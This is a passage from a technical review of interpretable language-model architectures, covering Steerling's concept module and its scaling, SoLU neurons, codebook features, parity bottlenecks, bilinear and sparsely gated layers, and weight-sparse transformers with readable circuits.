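The last two losses adjust only the unlabelled concepts and have no direct effect on the backbone. Guide Labs took two other measures to push the model to use its concepts. It applied 10% and later 30% dropout to the residual, so the model couldn't rely on it fully. It also replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, always at first and half the time later in pretraining. This makes leakage harder, because a true label can't carry hidden information. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, the match between concepts and the words they promote scored about 2.6 out of 5 when the replacement was phased out completely during pretraining, compared with 3.7 when it wasn't.

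Without the residual, every prediction would have to depend on the concepts alone. In another trial, removing it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, from about 36% to 31%, so Guide Labs kept it. This is surprising because *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a version without a residual that performed almost as well as ordinary models. The difference may arise because the newer design compresses the vectors of the unlabelled concepts, which leaves more information for the residual to carry.

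CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also combines named concepts with an unlabelled path. Its concept lists covered particular datasets, with entries like "sport" and "business" for news articles. According to Gao and colleagues, it uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the unlabelled path. In principle, this can detect more shared information than Steerling's independence loss, which detects only linear relationships. As with concept whitening, two parts of a representation can be uncorrelated and still share information. Codebook Features, a 2024 design by Tamkin and colleagues, avoids labels by building each representation from a learned set of vectors, whose meanings people then have to work out.

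### What the concepts cost

To measure how the concept module affects loss, Guide Labs trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models like Steerling, both with and without the module. The backbones had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach for each of several amounts of computation, C, and fitted a power law in which loss is proportional to Cᵅ.

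| Backbone | α, ordinary | α, with concepts | Fall in loss for ten times the compute, ordinary | The same, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

They describe the cost of the concepts as a small, fixed offset for each backbone. By this they mean the shifts in the exponents: −0.010 for autoregressive models and −0.019 for diffusion models. A second exponent, for how fast the best model size grows with compute, rises by 0.093 and 0.054. (The last figure is uncertain because they give the exponent for diffusion models with concepts as 0.686 in one place and 0.503 in another.)

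In a shorter summary, Madsen and colleagues say that the interpretable models have the same slope as ordinary ones and a small constant gap. The slopes in the table, however, differ by more than their 90% confidence intervals allow. Taken literally, they mean that the interpretable models catch up as compute grows.

Madsen and colleagues suggest that the concept module handicapped the small models, making improvement with size look faster than it is. The concept list was the same length in every model, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling. Steerling's loss supports this explanation. Extending the straight power law predicts a loss of about 2.25, while a curve that levels off predicts 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, much closer to the second prediction.

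The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract suggests. The budgets ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, and those for ordinary and concept models overlapped only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², but Guide Labs trained no ordinary model of that size on the same data. The results are good evidence that the penalty for adding concepts doesn't grow rapidly in small models, but they don't show how large it is at eight billion parameters.

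The comparison with other companies' models can't settle this either, because the models differ in training data and methods. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
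| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling's score is about 11% below the average of the other six models. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because Steerling used less compute, which is fair when comparing it with LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. The comparison with LLaDA is more worrying because LLaDA is also a diffusion model and scored 10 points higher with only about twice the compute. Part of that gap probably has nothing to do with concepts, since Guide Labs found that it had masked too many tokens late in pretraining and included too little mathematics and code. Further training only partly fixed these problems. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks and LLaDA averaged 54.7.

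### Do larger models become easier to understand?

The paper's boldest claim is that interpretability improves with scale. Madsen and colleagues measured it in four ways:

- Concept loss, as defined above, measures how well the model detects labelled concepts in new text.
- Independence loss measures the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts.
- Concept contribution is the coverage measure described earlier, the share of each logit that comes from concepts and not from the residual.
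- Concept alignment measures whether the words that a concept promotes most strongly fit its label. Mistral rates the fit from 1 to 5.

In the small models, all four measures improved with more compute on both backbones. Increasing model size mainly improved concept loss and independence, while adding training text mainly improved alignment. The next table compares the values predicted for Steerling from the small diffusion models with its actual values after each stage of training.

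| Measure | Better if | Predicted | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 91.5% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The predictions are fairly close, but they were made for the model before instruction tuning. Independence got much worse during instruction tuning. It had already worsened in the final third of pretraining, while alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell. More training therefore doesn't reliably make a given model more interpretable, even by these measures.

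A concept loss of about 0.002 is almost no evidence that the model detects concepts, because a predictor that ignored the text could score the same. In Guide Labs' tests, Atlas's classifier assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk, so a predictor that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), provides better evidence. It reports an AUC of 96.2% for concept detection, which means the model ranks a text with a concept above a text without it in about 96% of comparisons.

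But detection may not improve with size. In their earlier scaling test across three model sizes, Ismail and colleagues found that only independence improved. Detection stayed flat, as did a measure of how narrowly each concept focuses on particular words.

Alignment is the most interesting measure because the small models weren't trained directly for it. However, Mistral judged the fit, and it had also written the tags, scored the clusters and named the concepts. If it tends to find patterns where people wouldn't, the same mistake could affect every stage. Human ratings of the alignment itself would help check for this.

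Concept contribution counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so the 87.6% figure doesn't measure how much of a prediction goes through the labelled ones alone. The unlabelled share seems substantial, because the combined contribution fell from about 90% to 80% in one trial when Guide Labs compressed the unlabelled concepts' vectors.

People can interpret some of the unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. But people had to find and name these after training, so the part of Steerling's prediction that comes from unlabelled concepts still needs post-hoc explanation.

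Among small models trained to use concepts, those given more compute generally learned to use them better. The paper claims more than this, but its measures cover only the last step of the computation, so they don't show that larger models are easier to understand as a whole.

### Steering the model through its concepts

If the concepts affect the output, changing them should change the text. Guide Labs tested this with 72 random concepts. While the model continued a fixed prompt, they added a concept's vector to the activations in the backbone's later layers. Mistral scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

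| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to added vectors, which helped. Even so, the combined score for steering only about matched the earlier model's score when the concept was described in a prompt.

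These results don't test the exact sum, because the added vectors pass through several nonlinear layers before they reach the concept module. Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" directly from the sum lowers the logits of words about publishing, but it also raises the logits of words to which the concept contributes negatively, including "problem" and "breakpoints". To suppress a concept, Guide Labs therefore subtracts only its positive contributions and also steers the backbone away from it.

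In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs applied this kind of control to safety. It suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers, or copied the pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that". The share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%, a larger improvement than from finetuning a LLaMA model on 10,000 examples. The concepts can therefore strongly affect behaviour. However, the test used only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 0%. A fair comparison would also count how often each model refuses harmless requests.

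### What happens below the concept module

Suppose Steerling completes "17 + 25 =" with "42". The concept module might attribute most of the logit to "arithmetic", but that concept probably raises the logit for "43" about as much, so it can't explain why the model produced "42" instead. Atlas's labels mostly describe the topic of a whole chunk, so they are better suited to explaining why a text is about arithmetic than why it gives a particular sum. The difference between the two logits may well come from unlabelled concepts or the residual.

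Even if a labelled concept did favour "42", the sum would start from the concept's activation and omit the calculation that produced it. That calculation happens in the backbone, which holds about 96% of the parameters and has no named parts.

Guide Labs partly fills this gap with integrated gradients, which score how much each input token affected a logit. The method moves the token's vector in small steps from the vector for a mask to its actual value and adds up the effects. Although the model was trained on both masks and real tokens, it was not trained on the blends between them, so it may respond strangely to those blends. Ismail and colleagues also apply the method to concept activations, which links input tokens to concepts and concepts to the output. In the example, this could show that "17" and "25" both mattered, but not how the 32 layers added them.

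## Transformer layers changed so that single units can be read

Steerling's named concepts come after 32 transformer layers that have no named parts. To explain what happens inside such layers, researchers have to change the layers themselves. They have mostly changed the MLP layers, where they had found many polysemantic neurons in ordinary language models.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, an early redesign from Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with a "softmax linear unit", or SoLU. They reasoned that if a network benefits from letting features share neurons, a layer that makes sharing less useful should have clearer neurons.

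### How SoLU makes neurons compete

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron computes a number x from the token's vector and applies an activation function to it. A common choice is GeLU, which acts on each neuron separately and is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero.

SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on all the neurons in the layer:

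SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For neuron i, this means xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …). The softmax values add up to one, so one neuron's value can rise only if the total for the others falls. The exponential turns a moderate lead in x into a very large lead in softmax value. The table shows the effect in a layer of four neurons.

| Input | Softmax | Output | Length of input | Length of output |
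|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.8 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 | 0.5 |

With the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the large activations are four times the small ones before SoLU and about 80 times afterwards. Elhage and colleagues round SoLU's output to (2, 0, 2, 0).

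The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same magnitude, but the first represents a feature with one neuron and the second with four. SoLU passes on almost all of the first and only a quarter of the second. A feature with its own neuron therefore has much more influence on later layers, which favors putting important features in single neurons during training.

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, which closed the gap. They trained models with between one and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size. On benchmarks, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with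 no overall trend. Training slowed by less than 1%.

### The rating study

Elhage and colleagues rated 660 neurons to find out whether those in SoLU models were clearer. They took 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. The other 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU.

The raters, who were members of the team, didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

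The interpretable share rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with one to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons in each group, the increase in the 64-layer model is about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence for improvement in the smaller models is much stronger because the increase recurred at four sizes.

Elhage and colleagues don't know why the largest model gained so little. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well in deep networks. If the first explanation is right, the neurons are still interpretable, but understanding them takes more work as models grow.

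The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so competition between neurons seems to account for only part of the improvement, although 60 neurons are too few to say how much. One of the three raters was less willing to ignore weak activations and found a rise from about 20% to 60%, while the other two found a rise from about 40% to 60%.

The team found SoLU models easier to explore, especially in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress before. Many early neurons turned tokens into words or meanings. For example, separate neurons responded to "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. Some late neurons turned words or meanings back into tokens. One responded to the token "st" and promoted "rag", which helps the model spell out "stragglers". In the middle layers, one neuron responded to numbers only when they counted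 people.

### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU shrinks

The LayerNorm that rescued performance also undermines part of the explanation. If a whole vector grows by a positive factor α, the mean μ of its entries and their standard deviation σ grow by the same factor, so LayerNorm gives the same result:

LN(αx) = (αx − αμ) / (ασ) = (x − μ) / σ = LN(x)

In SoLU, every neuron has the same denominator, Z = exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …. Dividing by Z shrinks the whole vector by one factor, so LayerNorm cancels it:

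LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

Later layers receive exactly what they would without the denominator, but the raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, where the shrinking is still visible.

In a hypothetical layer of eight neurons, one feature gives neurons 1–4 an input of 1 each. Another feature gives neuron 5 an input of 4, and no other feature uses that neuron.

| Present | Neurons 1–4, after SoLU | Neuron 5, after SoLU | Neurons 1–4, after LayerNorm | Neuron 5, after LayerNorm | Neurons 6–8, after LayerNorm |
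|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out feature | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Single-neuron feature | 0 | 3.55 | −0.38 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.04 | 3.19 | −0.36 | 2.65 | −0.40 |

When the spread-out feature occurs alone, its neurons reach only 0.18, and a person might dismiss them as inactive. LayerNorm then enlarges the difference between them and the other neurons to 2, a strong signal. When both features occur together, the difference between neurons 1–4 and neurons 6–8 is only 0.04. The factor exp(x) still increases large activations relative to small ones, and LayerNorm can't undo that. The network can therefore keep using spread-out features as long as no strong single-neuron feature occurs at the same time.

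Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models did this. One of them checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of the body. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, but the team thought the difference was too striking to be an illusion. They took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that superposition is useful to networks.

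The rating study could not have revealed these hidden features because the raters saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning about this to the paper. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. They no longer consider ratings of strong activations a good guide for designing architectures. The 60% figure is therefore the share of neurons with an obvious main meaning, and it gives little information about what else those neurons do.

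In 2023 Anthropic researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and examined features across their full range of activations, while other researchers continued to redesign transformer layers.

### Codebook features: codes that are either on or off

SoLU layers could still carry hidden features in weak activations. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) removed weak activations by replacing a layer's activation vector with a sum of vectors, called codes, from a learned list, the codebook. The network picks the k codes whose directions are closest to the activation vector and passes on their sum, so each code is either on or off.

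Suppose the codebook contains (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and k is 2. The first two codes are closest in direction to the activation vector (3, 1), so the network passes on their sum, (3, 1). It passes on the same sum for (6, 2) and (3.2, 0.9). The network therefore discards small differences in strength, which helped concept bottlenecks leak information.

Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into trained transformers and finetuned the whole network to predict text, with an extra loss that kept the codes close to the activations they replaced. Performance was much worse when they froze the original network and trained only the codes, so the network evidently has to adapt to its codebook.

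The researchers first tested the idea on a task with known features. A four-layer transformer learned to continue sequences of two-digit numbers in which each of 100 numbers could be followed by only ten others. Some codes switched on for one particular number. When such a code was on, its number was present 97.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same rate of detection. When the researchers replaced one number's codes with another's, the network predicted a continuation of the second number.

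However, the network in this experiment used only one code at a time in each codebook, which made it much worse at the task. 64% of the steps it generated followed the rules, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the share to 96%, but anyone reading the network would then have to consider up to 128 active codes at each point.

The same trade-off appeared in a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles:

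| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 |
| Codebooks in attention layers, 8 codes per head | 2.74 |
| Codebooks in attention layers, 64 codes per head | 2.55 |
| Codebooks in MLP layers, 100 codes | 3.03 |
| Codebooks in MLP layers, 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 |

An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information separately. With eight codes per head, the 410-million-parameter model performed slightly worse than an ordinary model less than half its size. This is the version whose codes Tamkin and colleagues examined for meaning. It had no codebooks in its MLP layers, so its codes describe the information that attention moves but do not explain the MLP layers.

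Switching on the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. Individual codes also matched simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, much more precisely than neurons did. This comparison favours the codes, because the researchers picked codes that looked simple and then searched for neurons to match them. They did not test convolutional networks or image transformers. Gao and colleagues regard how the method behaves in larger language models as an open question.

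### Parity bottleneck layers: features the network doesn't have to store

A large codebook is slow to use because the network has to store every code and compare each activation vector with all of them in every layer. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) avoid the storage by calculating each feature's direction when the network needs it.

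Every feature has a number, and the binary digits of that number determine the feature's direction. Each coordinate of the direction depends on the parity of a fixed selection of the digits. It is positive if the selection contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number.

For example, suppose there are four coordinates, which depend on the first binary digit of the feature's number, the first and third, the second, and all three. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so these sets of digits contain 1, 2, 0 and 2 ones. Only the first count is odd, so the feature's direction is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length one.

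The actual selections come from the theory of error-correcting codes. Mack and colleagues proved that these selections keep the directions nearly perpendicular. In a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, the overlap between any two directions is at most about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

These directions have no meaning before training. The researchers hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because a network that can use only a few of them at a time will learn to assign meaningful features to them. Their main design allows each token 48 of roughly 33,000 features. To save time, the layer first picks 16 features that lie along single coordinates, then scores only features linked to those 16 and picks 32 more.

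The bottleneck sits directly before each MLP layer. It rescales its output to the length of its input, much as LayerNorm enlarges the output of SoLU, but rescaling can't recover the unselected features because the bottleneck removes them instead of shrinking them. The MLP layer therefore receives only the selected features. Attention layers still read the whole residual stream, because bottlenecks placed before attention led to less interpretable features in early trials.

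Mack and colleagues trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary models that reached nearly the same loss.

| Model | Extra training text | Extra time per token | Total training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters | 9.4 times as much | 1.47 times as long | about 14 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 times as much | 1.22 times as long | about 8 times |

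Most of the extra training time comes from needing more text, and the faster calculation does not reduce the amount needed. Storing a learned dictionary of the same size would have been even slower. In the larger model, it would have made each token take 3.15 times as long and increased the number of parameters to 4.5 billion.

Mack and colleagues compared the built-in parity features with features from sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models. One test used prompts such as "The nurse said that", which a model tends to continue with "she", and edited a few features to make "he" more likely. In this test and two others, flipping the answer took fewer edits with the parity features. The comparison somewhat favours those features, though, because a single edit could replace one parity feature with another. An autoencoder edit changed the strength of only one feature, so a replacement took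 two edits.

The parity features also showed almost no absorption, a common problem in which a general feature such as "bird" fails to activate for woodpeckers because a "woodpecker" feature activates instead. But they were harder to describe, scoring 0.80 in an automated test of how well descriptions predict when features are active, while features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so the researchers counted them as separate features.

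These results fit the distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness described earlier. The parity features are part of the computation, because they are the MLP layers' only input. People still have to work out what the features mean, and the bottleneck doesn't seem to make that easier.

### Bilinear layers: reading the calculation from the weights

A person who can read the inputs to an MLP layer may still not be able to follow what the layer computes from them. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) made this computation easier to analyse.

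Many current language models use an MLP design called SwiGLU, in which each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function, so a unit with weights w and v outputs (w·x)(v·x) for input x.

Every output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any direction in the output, researchers can put the weights of all these pairs into one matrix Q, so that the output in that direction is xᵀQx. A standard technique called eigendecomposition rewrites it as

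output = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The vectors e₁, e₂ and so on are perpendicular input directions, called eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues λ determine how strongly each one counts. The two forms are exactly equal. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a person can understand most of the output from a few directions. Researchers can calculate the eigenvectors and eigenvalues from the weights, without running the model on any text.

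Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the current word is a negation like "not". The second, x₂, is 1 if the context suggests that a word like "bad" will follow. The product can be written as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one input is 1, the two terms are ¼ and −¼ and cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The unit therefore detects a negation combined with a negative context.

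Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. When a negation appears in a context that would otherwise lead to words like "bad" or "sad", the circuit promotes words like "good" or "safe". Its output has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual output. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what the method can find but not how often it finds circuits this clear.

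They also tested small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like pieces of the digits, such as the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5. Keeping only a handful of them lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The eigenvectors also showed that models trained without added noise relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

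The larger language models had 162 million and 335 million parameters. Two eigenvectors approximated most of the output features the researchers examined, with correlations above 0.75 when the features were active. But those features came from sparse autoencoders, and the result depended on how long the autoencoder was trained. In one test, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstructions improved only slightly.

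This dependence is the method's main weakness. In a shallow image classifier, the output directions already have names because they correspond to digits. In a deep language model, researchers first have to find meaningful directions, which Pearce and colleagues did with post-hoc explanation. The eigenvectors can also combine several unrelated features, because they must be perpendicular even when the features are not.

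The change hurts performance very little. In a small language model, SwiGLU reached the same loss as the changed layer with 6% less training, but the difference vanished when both models trained for the same length of time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during finetuning. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy finetuned without the change. This is promising for existing models, but the experiment measured only loss and didn't test whether the converted model was easier to understand.

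### Sparsely gated linear neurons: choosing a small linear circuit for each token

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, goes further and makes every neuron linear. A neuron reads the token's vector z along one direction, a, and writes along another, b. Its contribution is

g · (a·z) · b

where g is a weight from a separate gating network. The gating network sets g to zero for nearly all neurons and keeps only eight in each of several parallel groups. For a given choice of neurons and weights, the layer is a simple linear map. It can still behave in a nonlinear way overall because different tokens use different neurons.

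The gating network can choose from a very large pool of neurons without scoring each one. If a million neurons are arranged in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the network can score each row and column, then search for the best combinations. This takes 2,000 scores instead of a million.

Making the neurons linear improved the model's predictions. Schug measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right words higher probabilities. The linear model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 18.2, and adding any of three common activation functions raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1.

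Schug compared the design with ordinary MLP layers and other sparse designs in models of up to four billion parameters. For the same amount of arithmetic, it made better predictions than the ordinary layers, so it seems to improve performance, whereas codebooks and parity bottlenecks reduce it. However, current chips are much better suited to dense calculations, so equal arithmetic doesn't mean equal training time. The largest training runs were also small compared with Steerling's, which used more than 12,000 times as much computation.

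The evidence on readability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. Because the weights g identify which neurons are active and how strongly, Schug used them as a fingerprint for the circuit that processes each word. He built a database of fingerprints from stories the model had not seen in training, then looked up the closest matches for words in new text.

The matches were often sensible. The circuit for "dog" resembled those for "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and the circuit for "Max" resembled those for other names. But the closest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. A person reading this model learns which words it processes similarly, but still has to work out what that processing is and why the gating network selected it.

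Schug also tested whether the circuits help the model recall simple facts from the stories, such as that the turtle was slow. He gave the model the start of one such sentence and replaced its gating weights with those from a sentence about a different character. This moderately shifted the prediction towards the other character's adjective. Replacing the weights at the noun worked better than replacing them at "was", so the model seems to retrieve the fact as soon as it reads the noun.

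These tests included no ordinary MLP layer for comparison, so they don't show whether the redesign made the model more readable. The comparison matters because Arora and colleagues had already found sparse circuits among the neurons of unmodified language models.

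## Transformers trained with most weights at zero

Codebooks and parity bottlenecks limit how many features are active at once, but each active feature can still affect thousands of others through the weights. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes activation sparsity from circuit sparsity in a short forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, while circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others. The most straightforward way to get circuit sparsity is weight sparsity, which means that most of the model's weights are zero.

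In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most weights at zero. They hoped to find circuits simple enough to draw in full. A circuit is a small set of network parts that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. (Leo Gao is not the Gao who led the survey of intrinsic interpretability discussed earlier.)

### Training with a limited supply of connections

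The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on Python code that larger OpenAI models generated. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in the sparse models has only a few dozen connections, whereas every MLP neuron in an ordinary transformer with 2,048-entry token vectors is connected to all 2,048 entries.

In each training step, a standard optimiser, AdamW, updates every weight. The training code then keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if half the weights are kept in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next update also changes the zeroed weights, so one can become nonzero again if it ends up further from zero than a weight that was previously kept. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually over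 the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Because zeros don't count towards the limit, Gao and colleagues could make the models much wider without adding nonzero weights. The extra neurons let more features have their own. Superposition also uses more of the allowed nonzero weights, since a concept spread over five neurons needs connections to all five.

The models also differ from standard transformers in some smaller ways. At most a quarter of the activations at each point can be nonzero. RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean and so turns zeros into other numbers. LayerNorm would change (0, 0, 4, 0) into about (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58), while RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square of the entries, here 2, and gives (0, 0, 2, 0). The models also have one dense part, a table of which token tends to follow which. A person can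 read this table directly, and the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to add to a variable using ".add" if the variable holds a set, or "+=" if it holds a string.

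For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the token's vector. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one entry and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

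The search, which they call pruning, gives every node a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node works as usual. If it is negative, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, a form of ablation known as mean ablation. The model's weights don't change. The search adjusts only the new numbers, to minimise

task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept).

With λ = 0.0001, for example, removing a node is worthwhile if it raises the loss by less than 0.0001. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues usually compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, where a circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

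Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues measured size mainly by the number of edges, which favours sparse models almost by definition, because nearly every possible edge exists in a dense model. But fewer edges do make a circuit easier to follow. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

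Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. More training text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

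### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Circuit size is only an indirect measure of understanding, so the team also chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges.

It relies on one attention head, which computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token. The head applies a softmax to the dot products of the query with each key to get the attention weights, then uses them to average the values.

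The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another tells the two kinds apart. The detector is positive for both. The other neuron is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the attention head uses the detector as its key and the second neuron as its value. The final token has a constant positive query, so it attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type.

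If the product of query and key is 8 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for the 19 other tokens, the opening mark gets exp(8) / (exp(8) + 19), or 99.4%, of the attention. When the mark's value is 1, the head returns 0.994 and the model closes the string with a double quotation mark, while a value of −1 results in −0.994 and a single quotation mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in total, including the nine that the circuit uses. This is few enough that a person might find the circuit by following edges, without starting from a task. An ordinary neuron has thousands of connections, too many to follow this way. However, a node may also have roles outside the circuit. Across all the training text, some of the nodes had exactly one meaning and others did not.

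### A circuit that counts brackets, and the failures it predicts

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]", as in the flat list `[1, 2]`, or with "]]", as in the nested list `[[1, 2]]`.

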